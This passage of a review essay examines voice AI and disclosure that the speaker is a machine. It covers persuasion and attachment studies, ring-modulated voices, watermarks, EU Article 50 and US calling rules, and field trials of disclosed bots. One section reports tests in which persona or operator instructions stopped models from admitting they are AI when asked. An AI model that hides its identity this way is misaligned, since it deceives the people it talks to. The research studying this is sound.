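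*How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, an online experiment by an overlapping team, found the opposite order. Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people written scenarios or recordings of an assistant's recommendation. Text on a screen persuaded them most, while a smart speaker's recommendation made them most worried about security.

The participants responded to a scenario rather than having a conversation themselves, so this result may reflect what people expect of smart speakers more than how persuasive the speakers are in use.

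People may also follow a machine's recommendation because it comes from a machine. *I would rather receive a recommendation from a voice assistant* reports two experiments in which people said they would be more likely to buy a practical product if a voice assistant recommended it than if a salesperson did. For products bought for pleasure, the source of the recommendation made no difference. Perhaps people assume that an assistant has no commission to earn. If so, being aware that they are talking to a machine would make them easier to persuade.

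The largest experiments on AI persuasion have no spoken condition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people exchanged typed messages with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems shifted political opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and they raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were dealing with an AI or ask whether they thought they were, so the results don't show whether that belief made a difference.

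The AI's advantage probably came from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People rated the restricted AI as more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, but it persuaded them less. The restriction also reduced the amount of information in its replies, so this isn't a clean test of human-likeness, but seeming more human didn't make up for giving less information.

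If the amount of information is what persuades people, an AI should lose much of its lead over human debaters when both sides speak. At a typical 150 words a minute, the AI would need about two minutes to say 294 words, and many listeners would interrupt. A human debater who talks for 95 seconds would say nearly 240 words instead of typing 54. The AI might win back some of its lead through charm, but probably not much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that adding attentive listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

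The same experiments suggest that text does not necessarily keep people alert. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. Text lets readers go back and check claims, but this helps only those who do so.

### Attachment

If voice makes people forget they are talking to a machine, they should also grow more attached to a chatbot that talks than to one that only writes. The main test is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 981 people to text, a "neutral" voice or an "engaging" voice, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The two voices differed in what they said as well as how they said it.

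At equal daily use, people in both voice groups ended the trial slightly less lonely than people in the text group, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt less need for it and less distress without it. On a 1-to-5 scale, the difference was 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. These differences are very small, but they go against the prediction.

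Fang and colleagues report that the advantages of voice faded among heavier users. The evidence of a reversal is limited to the neutral voice and two of the four outcomes. With that voice, longer daily use was associated with a sharper drop in time spent with other people and a sharper rise in compulsive chatbot use than with text. Participants chose how long to talk, so it isn't clear whether longer use caused these outcomes or resulted from them. For example, someone whose friends have moved away may well talk to a chatbot for longer.

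Voice itself made people use the chatbot more. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the engaging-voice group 6.16. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while six minutes was typical with the engaging voice. If keen people tend to become dependent in any medium, comparing the groups at equal use makes voice seem less likely to cause dependence than it is.

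Voice could make each minute of use less habit-forming and still leave people more dependent overall if they use it for longer. Fang and colleagues estimate that dependence rises by 0.10 with daily use. If that figure is per minute, and if the extra time causes the dependence, the engaging voice's additional 1.8 minutes would add 0.18 of a point, which more than cancels its advantage of 0.11. This is a rough calculation, and both assumptions are uncertain.

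The trial also cannot show whether any of the chatbots helped or harmed people, because every participant used one. Loneliness and socialising fell slightly across the groups, but the holidays or the time of year might explain these changes.

Fang and colleagues analysed the conversations with automated classifiers, some of them from a companion OpenAI project by Phang and colleagues on emotional use of ChatGPT. People disclosed more about themselves when typing than when speaking. The researchers suggest that typing is more private because nobody else in the room can overhear it. Disclosure matters here because people's awareness that they are talking to a machine is supposed to guide what they reveal. The chatbot showed empathy in 47 per cent of its text messages, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one.

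In Fang and colleagues' four-week study of ChatGPT, people who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend or thought it shared their emotions were more dependent on it at the end. The researchers asked about these perceptions only after the four weeks, so dependence may have produced the trust. Having these perceptions also doesn't mean that someone thinks ChatGPT is a person.

A later trial included a comparison group, which this one lacked, but did not use voice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day over three weeks either messaging Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, but people who attributed more human qualities to it reported that it had affected their relationships more,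 mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key link between wanting company and being affected by a chatbot.

The control group's results give a reason for doubt. People who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported that the games had affected their relationships more, and this link was about as strong as the one for the chatbot (0.31 against 0.30 in the statistical model). Word games like Wordle are unlikely to change friendships by seeming conscious, so some people probably give higher answers to both sorts of question. The more detailed measure of social health, which didn't ask people to judge the chatbot's influence, was unrelated to anthropomorphism.

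### Whether lost awareness explains the effects

Suppose an experiment finds that people accept more wrong advice from a voice than from text. To attribute this to reduced awareness that they are talking to a machine, researchers would have to show that voice lowers awareness and that lower awareness leads people to accept more wrong advice. Awareness would then be a mediator. In the simplest statistical model, the total effect of voice is c = c′ + ab, where a is the effect of voice on awareness, b is the effect of awareness on accepting wrong advice when the medium stays the same, and c′ is the effect of voice through all other routes, such as making a sentence harder to reread. The product ab is the effect through awareness, which is zero if either a or b is zero.

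Of the senses of awareness, only attention in the moment could explain these results, and none of these studies measured it. Standing belief can't explain results where everyone knew throughout that the adviser was an AI, as in the diagnosis experiment and the ChatGPT trial. Guidance of conduct can't either, because accepting a machine's wrong advice is the conduct to be explained, so the explanation would be circular.

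Several studies measured something similar to users' awareness that they are talking to a machine, but not the awareness itself. *Is voice really persuasive?* tested whether voice works by suppressing "persuasion knowledge", a person's recognition that someone is trying to persuade her. Other studies measured human-likeness, which is also a poor substitute. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 people in ten countries typed to a chatbot after being told that it was one. In the first of the paper's two studies, 68 per cent still called it at least somewhat human-like. In the second, a warmer, more informal design made it seem more human, but whether people trusted it more depended on the country, both in what they said and in how they behaved in a game played for real money.

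Voice interfaces may make people forget that they are talking to a machine, but it isn't certain that remembering would make them rely on it less. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated podcast to 60 people and told only some of them that it was AI-generated. Those who knew felt less need to check its facts. The study is small and measured a stated intention, but if people think of machines as reliable, remembering the machine could increase overreliance.

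Measuring attention would not settle the matter, because people who forget they are talking to a machine may also be tired or unusually trusting, and might have accepted the wrong advice anyway. Randomly assigning people to voice or text doesn't remove this problem, because it doesn't randomize their attention. A better experiment would vary attention too. Just before the wrong advice, half of each group would get a short reminder that they are talking to an AI, and the other half would get a neutral sentence of the same length. The invented figures below show the share of people who would accept the wrong advice under each of three explanations.

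| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| After a neutral sentence | 30% | 40% |
| After a reminder, if voice works by drawing attention from the machine | 30% | 31% |
| After a reminder, if voice works in some other way | 30% | 40% |
| After a reminder, if reminders just make people warier | 22% | 32% |

The reminder removes the effect of voice only in the second row. In the last row it helps somewhat, and a company could fairly advertise that, but the gap between voice and text does not shrink. The experiment would also need to include some correct advice, to check whether the reminder makes people reject all advice.

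An experiment would need about 3,400 people to distinguish the second row from the others if each person made one decision, and fewer if each made several. The 3,400 figure is about half the number of people Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their experiments on text.

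## Ways of telling people they are talking to a machine

A chatbot on a screen can display the label "AI assistant" throughout a conversation, so someone who misses it at first can notice it later. A spoken notice lasts only two or three seconds, and after that people have to remember it, if they were listening at all.

Klearcom's *What EU AI Act Means for Contact Center Calls*, a blog post from a company that sells services to call centres, lists poor audio, an interrupted recording and a misrouted call as things that can go wrong in those seconds. People are also least ready to listen at the start of a call. The man with the dental appointment may still be walking out of a meeting, and may say a second "hello?" over the machine's first words. If his wife answers and hands him the phone after the notice, he never hears it.

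Transfers cause a further problem, because a call can pass from a recorded menu to a voice model, then to a member of staff and back again. The notice may be dropped during a transfer, or it may no longer be true after one. A caller who heard "you are speaking to an automated system" could easily mistake the person who joins three minutes later for the same system.

### Announcements and reminders

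An opening announcement can tell people they are talking to a machine before they have revealed anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend an explicit statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant" and treat "assistant" alone as too vague. That seems right for a dental practice, for example, since it probably employs human assistants too.

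A live system could do better than a recording, because it can check whether anyone heard it. It could introduce itself as an automated caller, ask whether this is a good time, and repeat the introduction if the listener spoke over it. A full-duplex model already processes the listener's speech while it talks, so this should be fairly easy to build.

An announcement works only if the people running the system include it. Gausen and colleagues point out that a fraudster can leave it out, and that a well-meaning company may forget it on one of its phone lines. They also cite research on how people get used to notices and stop paying attention to them. An announcement doesn't help the woman with the smart speaker, who already knows she is talking to a machine.

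A reminder might help the user more, because it draws her attention during the conversation. The Commission suggests periodic reminders in longer conversations, particularly after an interruption or when the system's role changes. A change of role is a better trigger than a fixed schedule, because if a smart speaker has been reading out a recipe and the user begins to tell it about her boss, the reminder would come just as the conversation turned personal.

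Spoken reminders are more disruptive than a badge in the corner of a screen, which a reader can ignore, because a listener has to wait for the sentence to finish. Gausen and colleagues object that reminders spoil role-play for people who have chosen it, and the Commission warns of "banner blindness". A short tone would be less intrusive, but a caller who has never heard it before may not know what it means. The Commission accepts tones, especially for people with impaired vision, but only as a supplement.

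### A voice that sounds like a machine

An AI's voice could make it clear throughout a conversation that the speaker is a machine. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue for this in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, an essay first published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2025 and republished on Schneier on Security. They want every talking AI to pass its speech through a ring modulator, the device that made the voices of the Daleks in *Doctor Who*.

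A ring modulator multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady low tone. Multiplying one pure tone by another gives two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

sin(*a*) × sin(*b*) = ½ [cos(*a* − *b*) − cos(*a* + *b*)]

A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz (vibrations per second) also contains components at 400, 600 and so on, and the ear hears them as one note because they are all multiples of 200. A 30-hertz tone replaces each component with two, one 30 hertz lower and one 30 hertz higher, so 200 becomes 170 and 230, and 400 becomes 370 and 430. The new components are not multiples of 200, so the voice sounds rough and metallic. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz and an effect of at least 20 per cent.

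They say the effect works in any language and on a clip only a second long, that it needs very little computing, and that people already know what it means from decades of television. They made their own samples with a 50-line program. The effect should also remain audible over a telephone line. Traditional lines cut off sound below about 300 hertz, but most of the shifted components of a voice lie above that.

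The essay includes sample clips but no test on listeners. Several readers commented that the clips sounded like a bad connection or over-compressed audio. That is a serious problem for a disclosure, because the man on the phone is likely to blame the line too, and unlike these readers he would not have just read that the sound was supposed to be robotic. The essay predicts that people will "catch on quickly", which is possible if the large companies all adopt the same sound. Until then, a spoken announcement would be needed to explain the effect.

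Other readers found the clips grating or painful through headphones. One with slightly impaired hearing could barely follow the stronger version, which casts doubt on the claim that the effect leaves speech intelligible. Older people might have the most trouble with the marked voice because they are more likely to have hearing loss.

The proposal also covers too much. Schneier and Raghavan address companies that provide voice synthesis "in any form", which would include software that reads out the typed words of a woman who has lost her speech. The effect would wrongly signal to the people she calls that they are talking to a robot.

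The authors accept that criminals won't use a ring modulator. One commenter argued that the rule would therefore leave people more exposed, because once honest companies' machines sounded robotic, people would more readily trust a human-sounding voice. Suppose that out of 100 calls a man receives, 89 come from people, ten from honest companies' machines and one from a fraudster's machine. If all the machines sound human, 11 of the 100 human-sounding calls come from machines. If the honest companies' machines sound robotic, only one of the remaining 90 human-sounding calls does. He can reasonably be less suspicious of those 90, so he may be less guarded when the fraudulent call comes, though he gets no more fraudulent calls than before. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to spoken announcements and truthful answers, and few people would conclude that honest companies should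 conceal their machines to keep the public suspicious.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a pattern that the developer hides in the sound, too faint for people to hear but recognisable to software designed to detect it. The voice sounds as pleasant as before, but the watermark informs listeners only if their phone or telephone company checks for it and passes on the result.

Watermarks are difficult to use in live calls because the pattern has to survive compression and conversion between formats. *Inside Voices*, from Pure IP, a company in the telephone business, describes calls that pass through three carriers. Even a watermark that survives can only confirm that a voice is synthetic. A caller with no detectable watermark may be a person, or a machine whose developer never added one.

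Automatic detectors look for traces of synthesis in a voice, so they don't need the developer's cooperation. Gausen and colleagues describe detection in live audio as an open problem because of the delay and computing involved. Like human listeners, detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when machine callers are rare. Suppose that 20 calls in 1,000 come from machines, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of human callers. It would flag 19 machines and 49 people, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be false. Some of the people flagged would be those who use a synthesiser because they can't speak without one.

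A well-designed watermark should raise far fewer false alarms, because ordinary speech is very unlikely to contain the pattern by accident. Both methods are probably more useful to a telephone company or a bank, which can check many calls and follow up the suspicious ones, than to someone deciding whether to give their date of birth.

### A truthful answer when someone asks

Gausen and colleagues favour a different method, "disclosure by design", in which the model itself states clearly that it is an AI whenever a user asks. This method needs no screen and doesn't interrupt people who would rather not hear about it.

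They separate questions about identity from questions about a role. A companion system may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can play, but it must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. Some spoken questions will be harder to classify. "Are you really Sarah?" could be about the name or about whether Sarah is a machine. A truthful answer can also be complicated. Jordan Brown, a commenter on Schneier's blog, wanted to make it a crime to deploy an AI that lies about being one, but would accept any accurate description of the situation, for instance that the AI was interpreting for someone who didn't know the language.

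The researchers also considered a fixed password that would make any system identify itself. They rejected the idea partly because the password would protect only people who knew it, and partly because anyone who wanted to disable the feature would know what to target.

They then measured how often existing systems disclosed that they were machines. They put 20 versions of the question to six models in text, under 35 sets of background instructions, and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o and EVI from the company Hume, could also take spoken questions. Asking each question in six synthetic voices raised the number of tests to 42,000. Only an explicit answer counted as disclosure, so a reply such as "Okay, so like... am I a human? That's kinda deep for me" did not count.

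When told only to be a helpful assistant, most of the systems disclosed that they were machines nearly every time, though EVI did so much less often. Giving the model a persona with a name, age and sex reduced disclosure from almost 100 per cent to under 50 per cent in most of the text models. Asking the model to stay in character reduced disclosure further, and operators' instructions could suppress it almost entirely.

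A persona's effect matters most in ordinary phone calls. A dental practice has innocent reasons to give its automated receptionist a name and a friendly manner, and it might never think to check whether "Sarah" still tells callers who ask that it is software.

GPT-4o disclosed that it was a machine more often in voice than in text under every type of instruction. EVI showed no such consistent pattern. With only two systems and differing results, we can't tell whether speech in general makes models more honest about what they are, but a company that tests only the text version of its product can't assume the spoken version will answer the same way.

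The tests were simpler than real conversations. Each consisted of one question in English with no prior conversation, and GPT-4o received the spoken questions as prerecorded audio. A real caller is more likely to ask halfway through a call, perhaps as a joke. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own, although its grades agreed closely with those of human checkers on a sample.

The six models tested are also out of date. They included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek, but none of the full-duplex systems that companies now sell. The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as rates for GPT-Live or its competitors. Gausen and colleagues released their code, so repeating the tests on newer systems would take little work.

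In the researchers' tests, a few words of instruction were often enough to stop a model from disclosing that it is a machine. This weakens their argument that disclosure by the model is the only mechanism that the businesses using it can't remove. They acknowledge the gap and suggest that developers could reward honest answers about identity during training, include a disclosure rule among the written principles they train the model to follow, or train it to resist instructions that conflict with that rule. Developers could also add a filter that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and forces a truthful reply. These measures should help with models that companies run on their own servers, but when a developer publishes the model itself, a determined user can retrain it or remove the filter.

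A more basic limit is that someone has to ask. Gausen and colleagues give the example of kidnapping scams that use a cloned voice of a relative. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether her daughter's voice is coming from a machine. A truthful answer helps the man on the phone only after he has become suspicious, and the previous discussion of listening gives little reason to think he will. If he does, the answer lets him settle his doubt without relying on his ear.

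### The law in the European Union

The most detailed legal duty to disclose comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A dental practice that merely uses another company's automated receptionist is a "deployer", so the other company must build in the notice.

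The duty doesn't apply where the fact is "obvious" to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases that leave "almost no doubt". Knowing that AI systems exist isn't enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. The Commission counts a robotic voice as evidence that the fact is obvious and a human-sounding voice as evidence against. A company that adopted Schneier and Raghavan's ring modulator might therefore in some cases not have to announce anything, which would leave listeners uninformed if they mistook the effect for a bad phone connection.

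The guidelines go beyond an opening notice in three ways that affect voice:

- Software that makes bookings or negotiates for someone should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.
- A system should disclose what it is when someone asks, and also when the conversation suggests that the person is confused.
- Reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, conversations with children or people in distress, and companions to which users may become attached.

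These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, explained that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page updated on 5 November, now offers them in 23 languages and describes them as adopted.

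Article 50 also requires synthetic audio to carry watermarks or similar marks that software can read. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, delayed this requirement for systems already on the market. Those systems had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, and the requirement that different companies' detection tools work together starts on 2 February 2027, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The amendment did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and an inaudible mark can't replace that notice. The guidelines mention special exceptions to marking for "real-time ephemeral interactive sessions", which may include some live calls.

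National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Police may use undercover AI systems where a law authorises it, but an automated hotline for the public to report crimes must identify itself as a machine.

### California and American telephone calls

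California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The Act defines a bot as an automated online account, which fits a fake social network profile better than a voice on the telephone.

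The state's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. If such a system could mislead a reasonable user into thinking it is human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must also give a reminder at least every three hours. People using voice will seldom hear such an infrequent reminder. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, whose participants were adults, even the group with the engaging voice averaged about six minutes a day.

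As enacted, the law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. It also excludes stand-alone smart speakers that neither maintain a relationship across conversations nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. Older smart speakers probably met both conditions, but one with a current voice model that remembers personal details from earlier conversations may not meet either.

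Federal rules on telephone calls concern consent more than disclosure. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, anyone who calls a home line or a mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice needs the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and some exempt cases. In 2024 the FCC, the American communications regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act. Callers must also identify who is responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*. A machine calling for a dental practice can meet this requirement by naming the practice, without mentioning that it is a machine.

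The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed to fill that gap by requiring callers to disclose that they are using AI. CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, a guide from a company that sells voice agents, still described the matter as unsettled in 2026.

The FCC has been more active on consent. Its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, proposed that people who opt out of one kind of informational call, such as payment reminders, should keep receiving others, such as appointment reminders. The law firm Wiley Rein has since reported a change to these rules in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

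Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked the FCC to let political organisations call mobile phones with artificial voices without the required consent. Critics pointed to the 2024 New Hampshire primary, when thousands of voters received a call in which a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice suggested that they not vote. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

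### The law applied to the phone call and the kitchen

The table gives the likely result under each rule if the man and the woman lived where it applies. No court has ruled on cases like these, so the results are only interpretations of the rules.

| Rule | Does the dental caller have to disclose that it is a machine? | Does the smart speaker? | Sense of awareness protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, opening notice | Yes | Probably, at first use | Standing belief |
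| EU guidelines, reminders (not binding) | Rarely, on a short call | If she confides in it or asks for health advice | Attention in the moment |
| California, bots | Probably not | No | Standing belief, online |
| California, companion chatbots | No, if it only serves customers | Not unless it could mislead a reasonable person | Standing belief, and attention for minors |
| US, artificial voices in calls | No, but it needs consent and has to name the business | Does not apply | None directly |

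The man is far better protected in Europe. In the United States, he may have consented to automated calls on a form when he registered with the practice, and federal law then allows the call without anyone telling him that a machine is speaking. Advance consent is also a poor substitute for a notice. He may have agreed two years ago to "automated reminders", picturing a recording that reads out a date, not a voice that chats and says "um". The restaurant callers who reach Yelp's system have even less protection, because the consent rule covers calls made by a machine and they placed the call themselves.

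The smart speaker is the hardest case under the EU's rule. Its owner knows it is a machine, but the Commission judges obviousness by everyone likely to use the device, which in a kitchen includes children and elderly visitors. It also lists voice assistants among the systems that must give notice. The Commission's exception for the home covers AI that only helps to operate an appliance. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the same exception more broadly in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, giving a "home AI assistant" as the example. A cautious company would include a sentence of notice when the owner sets up the device. This takes little effort and would satisfy either reading for the owner, but a visitor who arrives later would miss the notice and still have to ask.

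None of the rules requires a machine to sound like one, so none protects people's ability to recognize a machine by its voice. The rules also don't directly ensure that people act differently once they know they are talking to a machine. The Commission names avoiding overreliance as one purpose of the EU's notice, so it evidently hopes that people who know they are dealing with an AI will weigh its advice differently, but the duty is only to inform them.

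## What people do once they have been told

Researchers working with companies have tested how people react when they learn that a caller is a machine. Across tens of thousands of real telephone calls, the results ranged from a collapse in sales to very little reaction.

### What disclosure costs the caller

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a sales call from a human worker or a bot. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe the offer in that experiment as an attractive loan renewal, which customers accepted or refused within about a minute. Some customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a bot, some learned later, and some never did.

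The undisclosed bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing before the conversation that it was a bot reduced purchases by 79.7 per cent, to about the level of inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The calls were highly structured, so knowing it was a bot seems to have changed how customers judged much the same performance. Some of the difference may be fair, though, because customers on shorter calls heard less of what the bot could tell them.

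Disclosing later reduced the loss in sales. Some customers heard the disclosure only after the conversation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. A customer who hasn't yet decided can still act on it then, but one who has already bought benefits only if she can cancel.

Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in sales to customers' subjective perception of machines, since the bot was objectively competent. But it was competent at selling, which doesn't give customers a reason to borrow. Sales figures can't show how many of the people who refused missed a good loan and how many avoided a bad one.

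*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a smaller loss. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads, had a bot phone 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Some drivers heard a plain version. Others heard a version that disclosed it was a bot, one that used fillers ("that, uh") and interjections ("mm-hmm"), or one that did both. The table shows how each version differed from the plain, undisclosed bot, in percentage points.

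| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who seemed willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 |
| Fillers and interjections | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Fillers, interjections and disclosure | +1.8 | +15.0 |

Disclosure alone put off about one driver in nine, but it didn't detectably reduce the number who wanted the load. Both results come from the same 10,703 drivers, so most of those put off probably weren't interested in the load anyway.

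The disclosure was also weak. In sample calls from Xu and colleagues' online appendix, the bot introduces itself with a Chinese phrase that literally means "intelligent customer service", then calls itself "the dispatcher" the next time it speaks. Some drivers may not have realised that they were talking to a machine, so a clearer notice might have done the platform more harm.

When the bot used fillers and interjections, disclosure reduced responses by about 5.5 percentage points, half the reduction seen with the plain voice. The researchers suggest that drivers trusted the more human-sounding bot more. But drivers may also have been less likely to take in a notice that came straight after "eh, that, uh… hello". Separating these explanations would require asking the drivers afterwards what they thought had called them.

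### Dealing with a known machine

In 2025 a recruitment firm used a voice agent called Anna AI to interview people in the Philippines for customer service jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, analysed 67,056 applications, which the firm had randomly assigned to a human interviewer, the AI or a choice between them. The agent told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and explained that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision.

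Five per cent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7 per cent. Even counting these people, 9.73 per cent of applicants assigned to the AI received a job offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

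In a survey, applicants interviewed by the AI rated their interviewer less natural than applicants interviewed by a person did, but they were about as willing to recommend the firm. Fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 per cent against 6.0). Only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so it may not represent applicants who disliked the experience.

When applicants could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. They may have chosen it only because it could interview them immediately, while human interviews took longer to arrange. The way the firm offered the choice may also have affected what they chose. Recruiters asked people who applied in person, and 69 per cent of them chose the AI. Among remote applicants, 82 per cent did. If a remote applicant didn't respond to the invitation, the AI phoned to offer the choice. Some people may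 find it rude to reject an AI interviewer that is already on the line, though the two groups of applicants may also have differed in other ways.

Applicants used fewer backchannels with the AI than with human recruiters, perhaps because they believed a machine doesn't need encouragement. Another possible reason is that the system was a chain of separate components rather than a full-duplex model.

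Borrowers cooperated less with a machine that asked them for money than with a human. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese lender whose automated callers had a synthetic voice that was "easily recognized as not human", and the paper mentions no spoken notice that the caller was a machine. In a random sample of borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time, humans called half from the start, and the AI called the other half for four days before humans took over.

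After those four days, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but 0.7 percentage points remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

The AI's limited abilities may explain much of this. It used fixed scripts, sorted what borrowers said into seven categories and called less often than humans did. Borrowers weren't noticeably more likely to hang up on it than on a human within the first ten seconds, so they don't seem to have rejected it simply for being a machine.

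The borrowers' promises are better evidence of what they felt they owed a machine. They were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay than to promise a human, and their promises to the AI also seemed to mean less. Among borrowers who spoke to a human, those who promised were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't, compared with only 13 points among borrowers who spoke to the AI.

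Some of that gap comes from the AI's mistakes. A research assistant checked a sample of transcripts and found that about a fifth of the promises the AI had recorded were not promises to pay that day. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would raise the 13 points to about 17, still well below 25. The comparison is imperfect because borrowers chose whether to promise, but it fits the idea that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, borrowers' awareness that they were talking to a machine affected their behavior without any formal disclosure.

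Undisclosed machines can do much better at the same kind of work. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports experiments in which undisclosed AI agents outperformed human debt collectors by 49 to 94 per cent when the agents displayed an emotion that suited the situation. These agents may have been more capable than the ones Choi and colleagues studied, so the difference in results doesn't show how much being recognised as a machine matters.

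### Why the reactions differ

| | Purpose of the call | How people could know | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Sell a loan renewal | Notice at the start | Same bot, undisclosed | Purchases down 79.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Offer a driver work | Notice at the start | Same bot, undisclosed | Responses down 11 points, interest about the same |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Interview for a job | Notice at the start | Human interviewers | Job offers up 12%, though 5% of interviews ended in refusal |
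| Choi and colleagues | Collect a debt | Obviously synthetic voice | Human callers | 12 points less collected by day 5 |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Luo and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure by comparing a disclosed bot with an undisclosed one. Jabarian and Henkel did not test an undisclosed AI, so their experiment can't show that disclosure did no harm. If applicants had not been told that Anna AI was a machine, fewer might have left and even more might have received job offers.

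Still, only 5 per cent of interviews ended in an open refusal, so most applicants were willing to continue. They had a strong reason to, because hanging up could ruin their chance of getting a job they had applied for. The loan customers hadn't asked for a call and lost little by ending it. The drivers were in between, because they hadn't asked for that particular call but made their living from such offers.

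The applicants also didn't have to trust the AI's judgment, because a human would decide whether to hire them. The loan customers had to make a financial decision based on what the bot told them, which is a sensible reason to care more about who is speaking, even if the bot's information is correct.

People have also become more used to AI since 2019. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure put customers off less if they had used AI before, which suggests that a sales bot would lose fewer customers now. The applicants' attitudes are only partly consistent with this. Of those who expected AI to affect them positively, 77 per cent chose the AI interviewer, but so did 65 per cent of those who expected it to affect them negatively.

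Whether people want the call probably explains more of the difference than the year does. A bank could test this by using one current voice model for calls that most customers want, such as warnings about suspicious payments, and calls that most don't, such as loan offers. It would disclose the AI in a random half of each. If familiarity matters more, disclosure should now have little effect on either kind of call. If wanting the call matters more, disclosure should still lead customers to hang up on the loan offer but not on the warning.

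The man with the dental appointment would probably stay on the line too, because he wants the appointment. A notice could still be useful to him. He might confirm the new time but phone the practice himself before giving his date of birth.

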